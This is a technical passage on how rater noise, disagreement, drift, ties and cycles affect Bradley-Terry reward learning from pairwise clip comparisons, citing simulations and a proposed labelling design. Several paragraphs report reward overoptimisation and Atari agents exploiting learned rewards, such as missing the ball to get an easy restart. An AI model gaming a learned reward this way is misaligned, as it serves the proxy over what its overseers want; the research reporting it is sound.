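If we now add nine near copies of C, making ten such clips, and again show raters every pair equally often, B's lead over A grows to 2.3 even though no rater has changed their mind. The formula then predicts that 91% of answers will favour B over A, although 60% of the raters prefer A. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reward learning is sensitive to near copies in this way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) raises the worry that the reward can come to depend on how densely the sample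 covers different answers. Both papers are about language models, but the problem seems at least as likely with clips, because an agent that keeps repeating one behaviour will produce many nearly identical two-second clips.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a result that covers all of these cases. Take a pair on which raters choose the first clip with probability p, while the fitted scores give it probability q. The mismatch between the two is

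p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when q equals p. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average mismatch over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it.

In the cycle, giving A, B and C equal scores produces a mismatch of 0.08 on every pair. Ranking them A, B, C produces no mismatch on two pairs and 0.74 on the third. Equal scores therefore fit better when all three pairs have the same weight, but the ranking fits better if raters never see the third pair, because that pair's weight is then zero.

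If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, one set of scores matches their preference rates on every pair, and the choice of pairs affects only how many labels the fit needs. When raters depart from the model, the choice of pairs also affects which scores the fit approaches. Even randomly flipped labels have this effect. If A is 4 above B and B is 1 above C, the three gaps should be 4, 1 and 5. With 10% of labels flipped, the preference rates imply gaps of 2.05, 0.78 and 2.14. The first two sum to 2.83 rather than 2.14, so no set of scores matches all three pairs, and the fitted scores depend on how often each pair is compared.

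Pukdee and colleagues checked this by simulation, with 16 items and two sets of choice probabilities. One set followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the other violated it but had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of labels rose from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second, where even the best-fitting scores give the wrong probabilities for individual pairs.

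A test on text data suggests that the choice of pairs matters in practice too. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. Models trained on the two datasets that emphasise safety reached about 74% to 75% accuracy. Models trained on the other two reached 78% and 82%, with the higher score coming from the dataset that also supplied the test questions. The comparisons in the safety datasets had much weaker links to the kinds of answers in the test.

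### Experiments with deliberate errors

The calculations assume unlimited labels. To see how errors affect the agent with a realistic number of labels, researchers usually corrupt some of a scripted rater's answers and measure how well the agent performs afterwards.

Ibarz and colleagues did this on nine Atari games with 6,800 labels per run. Simulated errors at their human raters' rate of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so in most pairs neither clip contains any and the scripted rater labels the pair a tie. That leaves few informative labels to outweigh the wrong ones, which may explain the damage. These agents had also begun by imitating an expert's play, which probably protected them somewhat.

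In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues found a different problem in language models. They trained reward models on simulated preferences and used them to pick the best of n responses, for n up to 1,024. With clean labels, quality kept rising with n. When they flipped 25% of the labels, quality rose and then fell. This is overoptimisation, in which pushing the estimated reward higher eventually makes the real results worse. Overoptimisation did not appear when they flipped 17.5%. Flipping labels accounted for most of the effect, while replacing one simulated rater with a varied group of 13 added much less.

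This is compatible with the finding that flips preserve order, because that finding assumes unlimited labels. With a limited number, flips leave random errors in the estimated rewards, and a search through 1,024 responses is likely to find one whose estimated reward is far too high. Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar on Atari, where an agent's score sometimes fell while its estimated reward rose, especially with noisy labels. These drops were temporary, since raters could mark down the bad behaviour once it appeared in new clips.

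Newer experiments on agent behaviour show that the effect of label noise varies a lot between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) used preferences to learn the penalties for unsafe behaviour and measured how far the learned distribution of penalties was from the true one. With a plain Bradley-Terry fit, flipping 10% of the labels increased that distance by 41% in a navigation task (from 42.7 to 60.1) and by 20% in a driving task (from 6.0 to 7.2).

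The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land using only comparisons between attempts, without a reward model. With clean labels, the average return was 262. When about 25% of the labels were wrong at random, it fell to 70, with very large differences between runs. When the same share was wrong but the errors were in comparisons of nearly tied attempts, the average was 258. With a bias toward whichever attempt came first, it was 250.

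Yu's explanation is that an error on a near tie does little harm because the two attempts were almost equally good, whereas random flips at a 25% rate also halve the signal from clear comparisons. A second version of the method subtracted the result that a Bradley-Terry model predicted from each attempt's position. It reached 259 even with random flips, so that error rate does not inevitably cause the collapse.

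*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) seems to find the opposite. The researchers trained three simulated robots with RIME, a learner that fits a Bradley-Terry reward and is designed to filter out labels that look wrong.

| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker, 10% / 30% wrong | HalfCheetah, 10% / 30% wrong | Quadruped, 10% / 30% wrong |
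|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 848 / 363 | 652 / 473 | 575 / 313 |
| Similar movements | 777 / 517 | 585 / 381 | 443 / 214 |
| Closest estimated rewards | 918 / 498 | 550 / 182 | 460 / 195 |
| Similar movements and close estimated rewards | 762 / 369 | 562 / 295 | 326 / 156 |

*Average return over five runs. Higher is better.*

Returns varied widely between runs, so many of these differences could be due to chance, particularly with 10% of labels wrong. But for HalfCheetah with 30% wrong, errors on the closest pairs were clearly worse than random errors.

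Two features of the experiment help to explain the conflict with Yu's result. First, RIME discards labels that differ strongly from its current predictions, but errors on close pairs differ too little to be filtered out. Learners without a filter often did better than RIME. Second, the simulated rater was wrong about all of the closest pairs, whereas a Bradley-Terry rater is never worse than a coin flip and Yu's proof requires an error rate below half at every gap. Someone who reliably picks the worse of two close clips has a reversed preference, and a reward model will learn it.

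Results with more realistic errors in the same study support Yu's view. Li and colleagues asked a small vision-language model to compare images of a cart balancing a pole. It gave the wrong answer on 45.8% of pairs, mostly ones that looked alike. The agent trained on its answers still reached a return of −201, where 0 would be perfect. When the same share of errors was made at random, the return was −2,237. An overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the damage, even when measured accurately. In a harder task with a robot arm and a ball, agents failed with both kinds of error.

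### When do more labels help?

A common defence of the Bradley-Terry model, that errors cancel out over many labels, is mostly right for independent flips. At a flip rate of ε, the signal from each label is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so ranking two closely matched clips as reliably as without flips takes 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. Extra labels can recover the order of the clips but not the relative sizes of the reward gaps between them. At a 10% flip rate, the estimate of a true gap of 4 approaches 2.05 as the team collects more labels, unless the formula allows for the flips.

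*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers some support for the defence. The researchers generated 300,000 labels with Bradley-Terry noise, 33.6% of them wrong. The trend found with clean labels still held, though the match was slightly less close, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels need larger samples before the errors average out. This is the most favourable case, because the errors were independent and came from the same formula used for the fit.

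Errors that raters share cancel much more slowly, or not at all. If the errors in any two labels have a correlation of ρ, then n labels contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand labels are worth about 20, and ten thousand are still worth about 20. Such a correlation could arise if a confusing camera angle misled many raters in the same way. If the correlation exists only within each person's answers, recruiting more people helps, but asking the same people more questions soon stops helping.

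Changing criteria are a different problem, because there may be no single right answer for the average to approach. In the earlier example with 70% early labels, the fitted gap is 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.21 from 100 answers and 0.02 from 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise, but the rater never had that preference. The actual gap was 2 at first and −2 later. Discarding inconsistent raters isn't a safe solution either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that it can change the majority verdict.

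When raters share a standard that differs from the game's score, the learned reward can pick it up, as human labels on Atari show. Ibarz and colleagues found that raters of Montezuma's Revenge penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Human labels did clearly worse than scripted ones in all three games. More labels of the same kind would only have reinforced these preferences.

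Some human data depart even further from the simulator's reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that human labels for a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the simulator's reward on 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise and compares it with randomly flipped labels in four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, where every method tested did worse as the flip rate approached 50%.

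Random flips are a doubtful model for these labels, because people who guessed on every pair would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the count includes ties or the dataset records answers incorrectly, a rate of 60% suggests that people were judging by something that conflicts with the simulator's reward. If the disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit with enough labels would rank the clips in the reverse of the simulator's order, and averaging would make that reversed ranking more certain.

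## Which noise models do the measurements support?

Researchers can change the Bradley-Terry formula in at least six ways to describe raters more realistically. Each change has a measurement that would justify it, but most of those measurements are weak or missing for clips of agents. In the table, g is the reward gap R_A − R_B and σ is the logistic function, so the plain formula is P(A over B) = σ(g).

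| Model | Chance of choosing A | Measurement that would justify it | Evidence on agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate λ | (1 − λ) × σ(g) + λ/2 | Errors on pairs with an obvious winner | Indirect: 2% to 3% wrong winners on a walker's speed and height |
| Noise level β for each rater | σ(β × g) | Some raters repeat their choices more reliably than others on the same pairs | Weak: ten repeats per person in a robot-arm task |
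| Ties, with threshold t | σ(g − t), with σ(−g − t) for B and a tie otherwise | Ties become rarer as the gap grows | Fairly good |
| Mixture of rater types | Average of σ(g) over types, each with its own g | People match their own earlier choices more often than they match each other | Scores from four raters of robot navigation, but no clip comparisons |
| Scores that change over time | σ(g at the time of the answer) | Early and late answers match less often than two early or two late ones | None |
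| Cycles | σ(g + c), where c changes sign if the clips swap places | One direction of cycle is more common when one person judges all three pairs | None |

The measurements best support the tie model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. In this model, a rater names a winner only if they perceive a difference larger than a threshold t. With t = 0.5, the model predicts ties on 24% of pairs with no reward gap and on 11% of pairs with a gap of 2. The model fits the walker data, where most disagreements involved a tie and raters rarely picked opposite winners. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) also extend Bradley-Terry to handle ties for language models.

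The 2017 shortcut of counting a tie as half a vote for each clip does little harm if ties are uncommon. At t = 0.5, it turns true gaps of 1 and 4 into fitted gaps of 0.94 and 3.88. At t = 1.5, where raters call a tie on 64% of evenly matched pairs, the fitted gaps are 0.62 and 3.18, so the larger is about five times the smaller instead of four. The walker workers seem to have answered "equal" on only 12% to 14% of questions about speed and height, so half votes would probably have been adequate for those questions.

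### What anonymous labels can't show

If a dataset has one label per pair and no record of who gave it or when, researchers can't tell noise, disagreement and drift apart. In the earlier example, where 75% of answers favour clip A over clip B, uniform noise and a stable split between raters fit equally well. Hidden ties and drift fit too:

| Explanation | Two raters agree | One rater repeats the choice | Ties, if the screen allows them |
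|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% | None |
| Three quarters always choose A, the rest always B | 62.5% | 100% | None |
| Half always choose A, the rest see no difference and guess | 62.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Everyone chooses A for three quarters of the session, then B | 62.5% | Near 100% after a short delay, lower after a long one | None |

*By arithmetic, with raters judging the pair at random points in the session.*

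Saravanan and colleagues work out how wide this ambiguity is for a single pair. Besides τ, the variance between raters' own averages, they use μ for the average answer (coded as +1 or −1) and α for the share of answers that would be ties if the screen allowed them. They assume that a rater with no preference flips a fair coin when forced to choose. Anonymous forced choices then reveal μ, but they are compatible with any values that satisfy

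α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

In the 75% example, μ is 0.5, so hidden ties could make up anything from none to half of the answers, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.75. A study needs repeated judgements by the same person to measure τ and a tie button to measure α.

Different kinds of disagreement also call for different remedies. Researchers can average out noise, but they may want separate rewards for people who disagree consistently. If half of raters can't tell a pair apart, it may not be worth another label. Saravanan and colleagues don't model drift, which would look like noise in their repeats.

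A poor fit doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because carelessness alone can make crowd labels as hard to fit as a mixture of preferences can.

### Can two-way choices identify types of rater?

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, make the stronger claim that pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify types of rater. They prove it with an example in which a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, half of raters have one set of weights, and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Since σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, the answers split 50–50 on every pair. Any other two groups of equal size with opposite weights would produce the same split, and so would raters who guessed at random.

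The proof is correct, and the same arithmetic applies to unequal camps. If 95% of raters share one set of weights and 5% have the opposite weights, the chance of choosing A is

0.95 × σ(g) + 0.05 × σ(−g) = 0.9 × σ(g) + 0.05

If one person in twenty wants the opposite of everyone else, the label probabilities are exactly those of the 2017 formula with 10% random answers. With one anonymous label per person, researchers therefore can't distinguish this crowd from one that guesses a tenth of the time.

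However, the proof of this claim requires some raters to have exactly opposite weights. If all raters like speed at least a little and differ only in how much they value smoothness, no two of them have opposite weights, and the proof doesn't apply.

It also assumes that each person answers only once. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that many varied comparisons from one known person do identify that person's weights. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of weights, so a neural reward model needs many. But people who compare clips often answer hundreds of questions, so their data could reveal a lot about types if researchers recorded who gave each answer.

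Another remedy is to ask each person to pick the best of three options, which identifies the types if the options vary enough. Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, who chose between short phrases. Giving users three options instead of two raised prediction accuracy for the opposite personalities from 52% and 55% to 58% for both. Models trained on plenty of data with known personalities reached 76% and 77%, so in practice the method was still far from recovering the types.

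*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous answers aren't enough to determine even the average reward across a crowd, because an answer doesn't record how strong the preference was.

### Weighting raters and tolerating errors

When several people label the same pairs, researchers can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing the right answers. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights raters' votes using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of their answers. Someone who often agrees with the others gets a large weight, and someone who answers at random gets a weight near zero.

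Chhan and colleagues simulated all the raters, giving each a different noise level and up to a 20% chance of accidental error. In crowds of 7, 11 or 15, the weighted vote beat a simple majority about 90% of the time, usually by 4 percentage points or less. The advantage was larger when raters differed more in accuracy.

The team then trained simulated robots on labels from two crowds of 15. In the crowd where weighting reduced label errors by about 4 points, robots trained on weighted labels did better on all three tasks than robots trained on majority labels. In the other crowd, weighting barely changed the label errors and helped the robots little. The method therefore helps mainly when raters differ a lot in reliability, and nobody has measured well how much they differ when judging clips. It also takes a lot of labelling, because everyone has to label every pair.

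The weights can also show that raters disagree about goals. In another simulation, 11 raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups on early training runs but not on later ones, when the robot had learned to do both and the groups no longer disagreed. A study that looks for types of rater therefore has to include clips on which the raters' criteria conflict.

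Chhan and colleagues assume that most raters share one idea of good behaviour and that their errors are independent. Their method would probably give a low weight to the fourth rater in the robot-navigation study, who was consistent but disagreed with the other three. That would be reasonable if the goal were to predict the majority, but it would not mean that the rater was careless.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, do not use a formula for choices. Their method, SARA, puts all the winning clips in one set and all the losing clips in another, with ties in both. A neural network learns a summary of the winners, and SARA rewards new behaviour according to how similar it is to that summary. A few wrong labels should matter less because the network learns patterns across the whole set.

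The researchers added errors to human labels. SARA's results were stable with up to 20% of labels wrong, while some other methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on particular datasets. With 40% wrong, every method got worse. This is good evidence that SARA tolerates artificial errors, but not evidence of which errors people make. SARA also doesn't predict how often raters will choose A over B, so its success doesn't favour any of the noise models in the table.

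Rajaram and colleagues justify their choice of error rates partly by citing studies of language models in which labellers disagreed 25% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers erred independently, that disagreement would mean each labeller was wrong only about 15% of the time (2 × 0.146 × 0.854 = 0.25).

Newer robot methods also mix real and artificial disagreement. *PrefMoE* (2026) combines several reward models to handle conflicts in crowdsourced and machine-generated labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) gives scripted users different weights, then changes 16% or 28% of their labels. A method that handles these conflicts may be useful, but its performance doesn't show whether real raters disagree because their tastes differ, they make mistakes or they change their minds.

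### Models that allow cycles

Some methods for language models drop the assumption that a single ranking lies behind the answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a network to look at two outputs together and estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π (a rule for producing outputs) that does best against its strongest rival π′:

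π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

In the earlier cycle, where each clip beats the next 70% of the time, an agent that always produces A loses to C 70% of the time. An agent that produces all three clips equally often wins 50% of its comparisons against any of them, so this mixture is the solution. Maximising the Bradley-Terry score does not favour the mixture over always producing A, because all three clips have the same score.

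Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture also represents a divided population better. In their example with three groups of people, a tiny change in group sizes makes a reward-maximising agent switch completely from one output to another, while the mixture changes only slightly. However, a robot that followed such a mixture would vary its gait at random, which people may not want.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred the most successful Nash version to a conventionally trained model 60% of the time. The team doesn't claim that this shows their method is better, because the two approaches relied on different preference and reward models and the team had not tuned them carefully. The test didn't measure whether people's preferences contained cycles.

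Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the Bradley-Terry scores and add a cyclic term:

log-odds of A over B = (R_A − R_B) + v_Aᵀ W v_B

v_A and v_B are vectors that the network learns for the two outputs, and W is a matrix that makes the term change sign when the outputs are swapped. In the simplest case, each v is a two-dimensional vector of length 1, and the term is the sine of the angle between the two vectors. Three outputs whose vectors are 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. A fourth output can still rank above all three if its score is high enough.

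To test this, Huang and colleagues built artificial cycles from ratings of language-model answers on several qualities, and added an answer that beat everything in the cycle. Their combined model learned this pattern faster and more accurately than a model with only a cyclic term. They also trained models on ordinary preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The combined model beat the best alternative by 1.23 percentage points with a small language model and by 0.85 points with a larger one. With the larger language model, plain Bradley-Terry and the purely cyclic model scored about the same (70.10% and 70.08%).

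These gains are weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers, which doesn't require cycles. Small changes to the design also moved the average score by similar amounts, from a fall of 1.14 points to a rise of 0.58. The theory requires the vectors to average to zero, but they did not, so the cyclic term may have learned part of the ordinary ranking.

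### How many answers would settle it?

The samples are too small to rule out most of these models. For example, the 68% repeat rate from the three-day study of text has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. If all the pairs were equally hard, any reward gap from about 0.8 to 2 would give a repeat rate within that margin.

| Goal | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 68% repeat rate to within 5 points | About 330 repeats |
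| Estimate it to within 3 points | About 930 repeats |
| Detect that people repeat 79% of choices but agree with others on 69% | About 300 of each kind |
| Detect the same difference if they agree with others on 74% | About 1,100 of each kind |
| Rule out a lapse rate of 10% | 60 obvious pairs without a mistake |

*By arithmetic, assuming independent answers. The third and fourth rows give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.*

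Classifying individual pairs is much harder. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee a correct decision about whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the reward or ask for more information. For one pair whose τ and α are each 0.1 from the cut-off, 95% confidence requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeats and 960 labels with a tie option. These are worst-case figures, so fewer labels would usually be enough, but researchers still need to pool many pairs.

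### A labelling design

A team could collect most of the missing measurements alongside its ordinary training data. Suppose it plans to have 20 raters make 5,000 comparisons of clips. It could add the following:

| Addition | Extra labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 11 complete triads, with every rater judging all three pairs in each | 660 | Agreement between raters, and the direction of any cycles |
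| 15 of those pairs shown to each rater again after a delay | 300 | How often people repeat their choices |
| 3 obvious pairs for each rater | 60 | The lapse rate |
| Rater identities, answer times and a tie button | 0 | Rater types, drift and ties |

The extra 1,020 labels would increase the total by 20%. They would take raters 51 to 85 minutes in total, at the 2017 rate of 3 to 5 seconds per answer. If the team used the same number of labels on new pairs instead, its standard errors would shrink by only about 9%.

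The triads give 220 sets of three answers, enough to detect a moderate imbalance between the two directions of a cycle if the team decides in advance how to order the clips. The 300 repeats could reveal a 10-point difference between how often people agree with themselves and with each other. Detecting drift takes more data, because splitting the 300 repeats between a short and a long delay would reliably detect only a fall in self-agreement of about 16 points. Detecting a 10-point fall would take about 720 repeats, which would bring the total extra labelling to 29% of the original labels.

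These numbers are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the answers are independent, although they come from only 20 people and 33 shared pairs. The team should choose the shared clips from every stage of training and include some in which one robot is faster and the other smoother. It should also spread out the three pairs of each triad and swap the sides of repeated clips, so that raters are less likely to copy earlier answers.

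### The case for plain Bradley-Terry

Plain Bradley-Terry is simple. It gives the agent one number to maximise, and because it has few parameters, it is less likely than a more flexible model to fit labelling mistakes as preferences. Six clips make 15 pairs. Their Bradley-Terry scores have five free values, because only the differences between scores matter. A completely flexible cyclic term adds ten more, so the model can match any win rates on the 15 pairs. With one label per pair, it would fit every mistaken label as a firm preference.

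Cyclic models usually restrict this flexibility, but even a single extra parameter can be misleading. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper about language models, fits a noise scale without assuming that it measures noise in people's answers. Its analysis shows that differences in response length can affect the fitted scale even when the normalised reward differences and the strength of preference stay the same. In clip comparisons, a noise level fitted to one rater could similarly reflect which clips that rater saw.

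A mixture of rater types also produces a separate reward for each type, so a team training one agent still has to choose how to combine them. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest loss to any group. Other options are to follow the majority or maximise the average. Fitting a plain Bradley-Terry model also produces a compromise between raters.

Bradley-Terry is therefore a sensible starting model for most current datasets, with ties kept and any lapse rate set from pairs with an obvious answer. A more complicated model should have to predict answers that were not used to fit it. A model that gives each rater a noise level should predict the same raters' answers on new pairs better than Bradley-Terry does. A model that sorts raters into types should predict a new rater's remaining answers from the first few.
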